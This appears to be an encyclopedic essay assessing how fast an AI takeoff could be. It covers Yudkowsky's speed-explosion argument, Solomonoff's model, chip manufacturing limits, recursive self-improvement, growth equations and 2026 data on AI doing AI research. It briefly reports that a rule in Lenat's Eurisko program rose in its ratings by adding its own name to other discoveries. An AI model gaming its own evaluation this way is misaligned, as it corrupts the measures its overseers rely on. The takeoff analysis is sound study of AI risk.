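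The essay starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky restates this as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work. For human engineers the three statements are equivalent, but AIs running on the chips they design would finish two subjective years of work sooner after each doubling. Two years after AIs reach human level, their speed doubles. They then do the next two years of work in one year, and their speed doubles again. The essay continues, "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

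### A series that adds up to four years

The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. The sum never exceeds four, because each term adds only half the difference between four and the total so far.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left before the four-year limit | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
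| 5th | 6½ weeks | 6½ weeks | 32 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 11th | 17 hours | 17 hours | 2,048 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about a million times |

A takeoff that follows this series from human level lasts four years, which makes it a soft takeoff. The eleventh doubling is the first to take less than a day, and when it begins the AIs already think a thousand times as fast as they did at the start. People who noticed nothing until the AIs were 32 times as fast would have six and a half weeks left, so the end of the takeoff could still catch them unprepared.

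The series would take only days if the AIs were fast to begin with. Researchers who started at a hundred times human speed would finish it in about two weeks. But most of the speed would then come from electronics being faster than neurons, which is the earlier argument, and better chips would only add to it.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also estimated that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021, according to *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post that quotes the essay's opening lines. Taken literally, the series would start then and end in 2025. Papworth was reminded of a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had grown from 170 to 85,000, would make up a third of humanity by 2019.

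The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. If each generation were both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, he argued, an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. After ten generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinitely many generations in that time, though he thought it probably allows speeds far beyond human ones. He noted that Yudkowsky's essay was by then labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its date or its argument from hardware trends.

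### An earlier version with a budget

Chalmers credited the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had worked it out with equations eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers instead of measuring their speed. He imagined a community of computer scientists that buys AI colleagues with a fixed yearly budget:

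dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community relative to the human one, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. R is yearly spending, where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years.

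Under these equations, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. He used the middle case, in which 10,000 human-equivalent machines cost $100 million and the budget is $10 million a year. In that case, the community takes more than five years to double and about ten years to grow tenfold, but it passes 100 times its starting size only six weeks before it becomes infinite.

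Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, and he identified the weak assumption as the cost of computing continuing to fall. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He settled on a forecast of at least hundredfold growth in those eleven years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is similarly restrained about timing and suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

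Yudkowsky's four-year estimate depends on more than Solomonoff's faith in new technologies. It also requires that thinking be the only limit on progress in chips, that each doubling of speed take the same amount of thinking, and that the AIs get new chips as soon as the design is finished.

### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

One regular commenter kept telling Yudkowsky that using computers to design faster computers was nothing new, since chip engineers already did it. The commenter argued that this loop was part of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky, who used "Moore's law" loosely for a family of hardware trends, replied in December 2008 with the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

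Yudkowsky compared weak feedback to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him annually. The bond raises his income once, but his income would keep growing if he reinvested the payments. To see which case Intel resembled, Yudkowsky imagined its engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed none of their technology. He guessed that a doubling would take about nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, receiving chips six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast.

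A commenter who had worked at Intel, partly in process engineering, disputed the first guess. A chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed, and engineers find those paths by simulating the chip's physics. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future might make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving that process takes many physical experiments. Much of that work would not speed up. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known chip design depended so heavily on simulating physics.

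The correction makes the existing feedback stronger than Yudkowsky had supposed, but it also casts doubt on his series. According to the same commenter, design cycles had stayed about the same length for years because chips had become more complex as computers became faster. If simulating the next chip takes a month on current hardware, it takes a month whether a person or an AI is waiting for the result. If the next computer is twice as fast but the chip after it needs twice as much simulation, the wait is another month. The wait would shrink only if the AIs used more computers or found better ways to simulate.

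Hanson objected more generally that the term "recursion" did not settle whether faster researchers would make growth accelerate. If it meant a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, growth might not accelerate, and if it meant accelerating growth, it was still an open question whether faster researchers would produce any. He called the model "extremely stark" because it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest models of economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that the useful question was whether giving Intel much better computers would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson did not see how to make that distinction in a realistic model. The testimony from Intel supports Hanson, since better computers would have transformed one half of the company's work and left much of the other half unchanged.

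Yudkowsky wrote that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and that it left out the interesting part of the problem because its minds became faster without becoming smarter. A few days earlier, in "Hard Takeoff", he had called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor". He also wrote that the scenario assumed robots' hands and sensors would speed up along with the chips, which the essay's opening lines do not mention. If the hands and sensors did not keep pace, he wrote, the equation should use their rate of improvement.

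### Harder doublings

One premise of the argument is that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. This is probably false, but the argument can still hold without it. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much thought as the last, the whole series takes eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years.

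The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That is an increase of about 15% per doubling, over about twenty-one doublings. If the thinking time AIs needed for each doubling rose at the same rate, the series would still add up to less than five years.

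Yudkowsky also considered a case in which human engineers would make no progress from 2020 to 2030 and then find a way forward. Engineers running on the chips would also be stuck for ten subjective years, but if they were thinking 256 times as fast as people by then, only two weeks would pass in the outside world. The same reasoning applies to any obstacle that thought alone can remove.

### From a finished design to a running machine

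New chips take months to manufacture. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments could delay brain emulation, points out that cheaper computing depends on large-scale production in ever more advanced and expensive factories. These factories make chips by building up dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said this takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, plus about six weeks for packaging and testing. Factories can speed up an urgent batch, but they can't finish it in days.

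Mistakes add to the wait. In 2024 a design flaw left too many of Nvidia's new Blackwell AI chips unusable, so Nvidia had to alter them, and large-scale production slipped by months. Installing chips also takes time. That year Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to set up 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis, which was fast enough to surprise the industry. A new manufacturing process may require a new plant. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first modern factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024.

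So about half a year passes between a finished design and a working cluster, even when a factory is ready and nothing goes wrong. The table shows how such a delay changes the series if part of each two-year doubling is physical work that never gets faster.

| Physical work in each doubling | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 week | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 4 months |
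| 3 months | 6 years | 8½ years |
| 6 months | 8 years | 13 years |

If each doubling requires six months of physical work, the series never reaches doublings that take hours or minutes. Even AIs that thought a hundred times as fast as people from the first day would need just over five years for ten doublings, and would spend nearly all of that time waiting for the physical work to finish.

While they wait for the factory, the AIs might design several generations of chips ahead and build only the last. At 32 times human speed, six months gives them sixteen subjective years, enough to design eight more doublings. If all eight worked without any test chips, the next delivery would make the AIs 256 times as fast. Human engineers have never been able to skip so far ahead, because they learn how to make smaller transistors partly by making them and seeing what fails. Better simulation could replace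 some of those experiments, but nobody knows how many. Even so, the AIs would have to wait months for the new chips.

### What AI has sped up so far

AI already helps to design the chips it runs on. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange the components on several generations of its AI chips. Google says AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months, although other chip researchers have disputed the comparison. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming chip. These systems speed up chip design, but they don't shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory.

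The feedback from faster computers to faster computer design is real, and it is an independent reason to expect AIs to speed up. The argument gives a rate of two years of research per doubling of speed. At that rate, takeoff would take four years for AIs that start at human speed, and manufacturing would make it longer. The last doublings would take days or hours only if chips took no time to make.

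AlphaEvolve's other results avoided that delay. It also rewrote a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models, making it 23% faster and cutting total training time by 1%. Google could use the new code right away on chips it already owned.

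## An AI rewriting its own code

Yudkowsky considered an AI's ability to rewrite its own code the most important reason to expect a hard takeoff. AlphaEvolve's change to Gemini's training code is a small example. An AI is a program, so an AI that can program can improve the program it runs on. The improved AI is a better programmer and finds improvements that the earlier version missed, and the cycle continues without people. New code doesn't have to be manufactured, so an AI could be running its next version minutes after writing it.

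The loop's speed depends on the size of each improvement and the time it takes. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If each round made training 1% faster than the last, doubling the speed would take seventy rounds. That would be about three days if each round took an hour, or more than seventeen years if each took three months.

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky explained why he expected this loop to differ from earlier progress. Human knowledge grows ever faster because what people know helps them learn more, but the brains that do the learning have barely changed in 50,000 years. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, a discovery also improves the mind that makes the next discovery. A program has to be fairly intelligent before its changes to itself help much, so he did not think self-improvement was an easy way to build an AI. He expected human programmers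 to do nearly all the useful work early in an AI's development.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In 1998 Yudkowsky described the loop in terms of intelligence, power and efficiency. Power is the computing power available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run, so growth has to come from intelligence and efficiency. A more intelligent AI writes more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent.

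The outcome depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings. If an AI gains ten points of ability, uses them to gain five more, then two and a half, and so on, it will stop about twenty points above where it started, and Yudkowsky would say it had "bottlenecked". If each gain instead leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point and keeps improving.

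A stuck AI might get past some bottlenecks by working more slowly, for example by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed. Yudkowsky thought this might not help an AI that did not understand its own architecture, the overall design of its mind. Such an AI could speed up its existing abilities but not design new ones. He guessed that this lack of understanding would be the last bottleneck before a takeoff.

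### What Eurisko did, and where it stopped

The best evidence available to him was Lenat's Eurisko, which came closer to rewriting itself than any other well-known program of its time. Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code and keeping the interesting results. AM eventually stopped finding interesting ideas because its rules for finding them never changed. Eurisko could work on its own rules just as it worked on any other subject.

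Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981, when Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of *Traveller*, a game of space battles. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with Eurisko. Lenat steered the program's work throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Self-modification also went wrong in ways Lenat had not foreseen. One rule that Eurisko created rose almost to the top of the program's ratings by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

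Eurisko eventually ran out of improvements too. In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that its "great acknowledged lack" was that it could not program new domains, or subjects for itself to work on. He took this as a precedent for the bottleneck he expected. In his 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", he wrote that Eurisko's improvements had not led to enough further improvements. He found this unsurprising because the program changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules.

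Lenat and a colleague, John Seely Brown, had argued more specifically in 1984 that AM did well because its programming language, Lisp, suited mathematics so closely that a small change to a piece of code often produced another meaningful idea. In subjects without that close fit, most small changes produce nonsense. A program that understood what its code was for could avoid most of the nonsense, but Eurisko lacked that understanding.

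Eurisko therefore shows that a program can improve some of its own rules and that those improvements can stop. It is poor evidence about a program that understands code as well as people do. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that the field had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis instead of reusing its methods, though he accepted that reports of its results may have been mildly exaggerated.

### Stages of self-improvement

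The same 2002 paper divides progress toward full self-improvement into stages. The table lists the stages for how well an AI understands its own code. A compiler is a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor.

| Stage | What the AI can do to its own code |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make it run faster without changing its method, as a good compiler does |
| 2 | Replace one method with another that serves the same purpose |
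| 3 | Invent a new method and test whether it makes some part of its thinking work better |
| 4 | Design a new thought process and fit it into the mind as a whole |

The paper also lists stages according to who makes the improvements. In the first, the AI is no more useful to its programmers than a compiler. In the last, it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, although they are still better at it or have more time. Yudkowsky pointed out that the list omitted the obvious next stages, in which the AI contributes as much as its programmers and then more. AI researchers treated talk of such stages as taboo.

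He thought an AI might overtake people at programming before it matched them overall, because people are so badly equipped for the work. He compared a human programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and must work out where to put every dot. An AI could have a "codic" sense that let it perceive the structure of code as directly as people see shapes.

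One reader of "Hard Takeoff", the 2008 post in which Yudkowsky repeated the comparison, doubted that the missing sense mattered much, because painting with a brush is not a natural skill either and painters get good at it through practice. Language models support this view, since they learned to program from huge amounts of code and practice, without any special sense for it. But Yudkowsky was right that programming would come early. According to an October 2026 report by Infobae, a news site, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code in September.

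By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer thought that programming ability would be enough for a hard takeoff. In "Hard Takeoff" he wrote that the AI would also have to be able to do AI theory, so that it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, as well as its own source code. He expected "the real FOOM" to begin then, at around human-level ability, though he called his sense of the timing untrustworthy. A reader replied that if an AI has to become that capable first, people might have years or decades of warning.

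### The growth equation

Yudkowsky also wrote the loop as an equation in "Hard Takeoff", using the form that describes compound interest. A slightly more general version covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is the AI's ability, which starts at 1, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that ability grows. The exponent r describes the returns on self-improvement. If r is 1, an AI with twice the ability improves itself twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves itself four times as fast. The constant c is the initial growth rate. If c is 1 per year, the AI would need a year to double its ability at its initial pace.

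When r is 1, the solution is I = e^(ct), which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other r, it is:

I = [1 + (1 − r) × c × t]^(1/(1 − r))

If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is ½, for example, ability is (1 + ct/2)², and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and ability becomes infinite after a finite time, 1/((r − 1) × c). If r is 2, for example, ability is 1/(1 − ct), which becomes infinite when t equals 1/c. As Solomonoff said of his own equations, an infinity means that the formula no longer describes anything real.

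In all these solutions, time appears only multiplied by c. Changing c from once a year to once an hour speeds everything up by a factor of 8,766 without changing the shape of the curve. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in ability takes.

| Returns on self-improvement | c = 1 per year | c = 1 per day | c = 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (r = ½) | 61 years | 61 days | 2½ days |
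| Proportional (r = 1) | 7 years | 7 days | 7 hours |
| Explosive (r = 2) | 1 year | 1 day | 1 hour |

An AI with diminishing returns and a timescale of one hour finishes in two and a half days, while one with explosive returns and a timescale of one year takes a year. Nearly all arguments about recursive self-improvement concern r, the returns to improvement. A takeoff of days or hours also needs a large c, which sets the speed, and showing that each improvement leads to a bigger one doesn't establish that c is large.

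In some published models, growth is explosive but takes months rather than days or hours. The philosopher David Thorstad describes one by Bostrom in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, is a physical example of the same thing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained that every 10,000 neutrons in it produced about 10,006 in the next generation. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch his instruments and shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately, called prompt neutrons, had multiplied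 at the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

### "Why not estimate m?"

Yudkowsky acknowledged more than once that his argument did not show how long takeoff would take. In 2002, he wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin and that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur after this point is reached". In 2008, he made only the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM", because he thought insights, bottlenecks and windfalls would make the course of a hard takeoff too irregular to predict quantitatively.

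A reader called Phil objected that if Yudkowsky could not make quantitative predictions, he had no grounds for allowing a FOOM of an hour or a day while excluding one of six months. Phil also argued that the AI would at first develop on a human timescale, since people would do all the early work on it and it would depend on the human economy for a while afterwards.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the small gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought a takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans was a similarly small target. This argument is general and does not depend on self-rewriting, but it does not give a duration either. Another reader suggested that a lower limit on growth would be enough to show that a FOOM was inevitable. That is true, but it would require a lower limit on c, and nobody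 in the discussion proposed one. A later reader asked, "Why not estimate m?", using the name for the constant in Yudkowsky's equation.

In 2013, Yudkowsky still left open how long it would take to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, writing that it "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He included seconds because a processor can carry out billions of steps per second. He thought formal models might one day confirm that AI would go FOOM, but he did not claim to know exactly how fast.

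One critic tried to estimate the constant by assuming that an AI becomes as good at research as the whole human AI community in 2080, after eighty years of work on the problem. If the AI then adds one year's worth of progress each year, it improves by a little over 1% a year and needs more than fifty years to double.

That result depends on measuring ability in years of research, so that the eightieth year adds only an eightieth to the total. Efficiency is easier to measure and gives a very different answer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result about every six months. An AI that only matched the human research community would therefore start by doubling its efficiency every six months, about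 a hundred times faster than the critic's figure. To double it in a day, the AI would have to do research about 180 times as fast as the community does.

### How much improvement is left?

Some programmers doubted that the loop could run for long at any speed. For a given task and machine, there is a best possible program, and a program that is already 25% as efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers also tend to gain the most from choosing the right general method, and less and less from adjusting the details. Critics cited compilers as evidence. By 2001, about thirty years of compiler research had made typical programs run only three to eight times as fast.

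This comparison keeps the program the same and improves only its translation into machine instructions. When people also replaced the method, the gains were much larger. Better methods made simulations of electrically conducting fluids, for example, roughly a thousand times faster. The first human-level AI would probably use many new and inefficient methods, so it would have more to gain than a mature program.

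Software in general has improved very unevenly. In a survey that Forethought cites, close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly become more efficient over several decades, even on very large problems. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter more than once a year. AI has been among the faster fields. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. These figures don't show how close a mind can get to the best possible program, because nobody knows what that program would look like.

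### Chess, drugs and diminishing returns

A program with plenty of room to improve might still improve slowly. The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue this in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The best programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, although their hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

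If designing AIs is like playing chess, a far more intelligent machine would be only somewhat better at designing its successor. Felten calculated that if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, the growth is barely faster than linear and there is no explosion. He said nobody could know whether machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible.

The straight line partly reflects the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 200 means odds of about 3.2 to 1. A program that gains 100 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each time, so the odds grow exponentially. Felten's conclusion holds only if the ability to design AIs behaves like the rating rather than the odds, and chess results cannot show whether it does.

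Yudkowsky had already used chess to make the opposite point, that better software can more than make up for weaker hardware. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary computer with about a fifth of Deep Blue's processing speed, although people needed about a decade to write the better software.

Yudkowsky's main answer to the claim of diminishing returns came from human evolution. Natural selection improves brains by blind trial and error, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Brains also grew larger during this time, so the record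 mixes better hardware with better software. At most, the evidence suggests that r is not very low. Each step took something like a million years, so the record is not evidence that an AI's improvements would come quickly.

Thorstad drew on the history of research productivity. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Replacing human researchers with AIs does not make the remaining discoveries easier, and even a slight decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

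He also argued that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth usually levels off. A 1960 paper fitted a curve to world population growth that became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion and its growth had been slowing for decades.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this alone does not stop growth from accelerating. As with chips, acceleration depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the researchers improve. Human researchers hardly improve from one decade to the next, so they offset almost none of the rising difficulty. Researchers who double in number or speed after each discovery could offset much of it.

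### Changing a trained network

In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would prefer quick improvements to large ones. If the AI can keep reinvesting, an investment that multiplies its ability by 1.001 in an hour is vastly better than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, because the hourly gain compounds to about 6,400-fold over a year. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its code before it thought of building chip factories.

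But an AI can make hourly gains only if it can redesign its own mind within an hour, and current systems are not built to allow this. A large language model's ability lies mostly in its learned numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time. Nobody knows how to make a model a generally better thinker by editing those numbers by hand, and the model has no code for reasoning that it could rewrite.

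In 2008, the reader of "Hard Takeoff" who had guessed that a mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients argued that an AI might not understand its own network. People nearly understood how a single neuron works, the reader wrote, but were far from understanding the whole brain, and an AI might be in the same position. It could still build a better AI, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Somebody replied that there is nothing magic about the word "self", since an AI that can write a better AI has achieved the same thing. That is a good answer to doubts about whether the loop exists. But building a successor instead of rewriting itself still affects the speed, because somebody has to train the successor.

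Developers usually try ideas on small models first, then combine the best ones in a large training run, train the result further on particular skills and test it. The large run alone can take months. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs a training run, the first run takes two months, and the AI's thinking takes no time. The total time then depends on how the AI uses the efficiency gains.

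| Use of each doubling in efficiency | Next run takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| All on a more capable model | 2 months | 20 months |
| Shared equally between capability and speed | 6 weeks | 6½ months |
| All on a shorter run | 1 month | 4 months |

In the bottom row, the AI's tenth run lasts about three hours, but the AI has used every gain to run faster and is no more capable than when it started. It could then use the whole thousandfold saving in one more two-month run and have a far more capable successor six months after the first run began. In every row, the first run takes two months, and nothing else happens until it ends.

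Forethought accepts that long training runs would slow an explosion. It suggests a workaround like the one in the bottom rows: developers use better algorithms to shorten each run and each experiment. A fixed stock of computers also limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and Forethought expects more efficient experiments to ease that limit too.

Developers can improve a finished model without another large training run by giving it better instructions, better tools or a short period of extra training, which may take hours or days. On particular tasks, a single innovation of this kind has often improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a hundredfold increase would. An AI that found many of them in quick succession could improve a great deal in a week. This is the closest current systems come to the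 rewriting that Yudkowsky imagined. No one knows how far a model can improve this way before it needs another large training run.

### Measuring the returns

Data from the 2020s allow a rough estimate of r. Forethought asks whether software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Suppose AIs do the research, and doubling the total research ever done on AI more than doubles software efficiency. The same computers can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last.

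The training efficiency of language models has doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running them has halved every 3.6 months by one informal estimate, though this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models, and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means that r in the growth equation is probably above 1.

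A small difference in this ratio has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If each doubling of accumulated research brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six months. If it brings only 0.8, the same gain takes about two years. Both are far longer than days, since the first doubling alone takes a month.

The estimate uses the number of human researchers to represent research effort, but the computing power available for their experiments was also growing, and much faster. In a software explosion, the stock of computers stays fixed. If past progress owed more to bigger experiments than to extra people, AI researchers without extra computers would achieve less than the trend suggests.

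Forethought concludes that the first systems able to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically more advanced ones "within months". A companion study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. The result depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. In a discussion of the study, its author agreed it was a fair criticism that this limit was far more uncertain than the simulations assumed, which would leave more room for very dramatic explosions.

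*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that even without any acceleration, the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, doubling every eleven weeks. Each year, models would become ten times as efficient to run, and there would be 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. The authors expect this pace to continue at least until AI matches human research effort.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

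The leading developers now measure how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

On Yudkowsky's 2002 scale, this is close to the last stages he listed, where AI does a large share of the work but people still drive the progress. It does not yet imply a large speedup. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

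In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An automated researcher that was weak at one necessary step would have to wait for a person at that step, however quickly it did the others.

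Google DeepMind looked for an effect on overall progress and found no significant one. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at the same rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant that it helped with particular models, which would not necessarily change the long-run trend.

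The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave more weight to the signs of acceleration. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reported that every author thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. It put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. These are some of the shortest timelines that any established group has published, and they suggest that the step from automated researcher to superhuman AI would take between a few months and a few years.

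## General arguments that a slow takeoff was unlikely

Besides pointing to particular sources of speed, such as fast transistors and self-rewriting code, Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff would require a coincidence. Human intelligence and human schedules have no special status in nature, so it would be surprising if an AI stayed near human level for long or improved at a pace that suited people. If that is right, we can expect a fast takeoff without knowing what will cause it.

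### The narrow human range

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers had been embarrassed by old promises and were reluctant to discuss human-level AI, let alone anything beyond it. Evolutionary psychologists, who study how natural selection shaped the mind, by contrast learn not to treat humans as the best that evolution can do. He argued that we see intelligence at the human level because humans were the first animals intelligent enough to notice it. *Homo sapiens* has existed only briefly compared with *Homo erectus*, so the record contains no sign that natural selection had reached a limit.

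Yudkowsky thought that if there was a limit on intelligence, it would be "an astonishing coincidence" if it lay at the human level. He added that even a limit on what evolution can do with neurons might not apply to programmers working with transistors. He concluded that an AI could remain well below human level or well above it, but that there was no reason to expect one to spend long in between.

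In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) added that the range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". He compared IQ differences to height differences of a few millimetres among giants, and argued that people notice differences in intelligence because they compete with other people and not with lizards.

When Yudkowsky showed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter a diagram that put the village idiot next to Einstein, Hofstadter thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Readers pointed out that the diagram's scale had no units. The two men are almost at the same point if the scale measures how much design work a brain requires, because evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain and people differ only in details. But if it measures which problems a mind can solve, Einstein may be further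 from the idiot than the idiot is from a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can exaggerate the gap by choosing a biased unit, such as how often a mind has invented general relativity. That is fair, but a takeoff depends on the ability to do AI research, and the human range on that measure is wide because most people lack the ability.

The argument is good evidence that AI will not stop at human level, but it doesn't follow that AI will pass that level in days. A takeoff also continues to abilities far beyond the top of the human range.

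Yudkowsky expected fast progress just above human level because, as he said in an exchange with Hanson, an AI could surpass people simply by correcting their flaws. He thought the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster, because scientists spend so much time chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas and going to the bathroom. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

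### How long AI took to cross the range

AI has now crossed the human range in several skills, so we can check how long it took. In chess it took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about the level of a human beginner, roughly 800 Elo. That rating comes from a graph by Moravec whose sources AI Impacts could not find. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating before or since. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558.

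Chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year after passing it. Their improvement continued past the level of the best human players, as Yudkowsky's argument implies, but it did not speed up much.

The companion pages *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* also report crossing times of decades. AI Impacts (2020) found that image recognition programs took only three years to get from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

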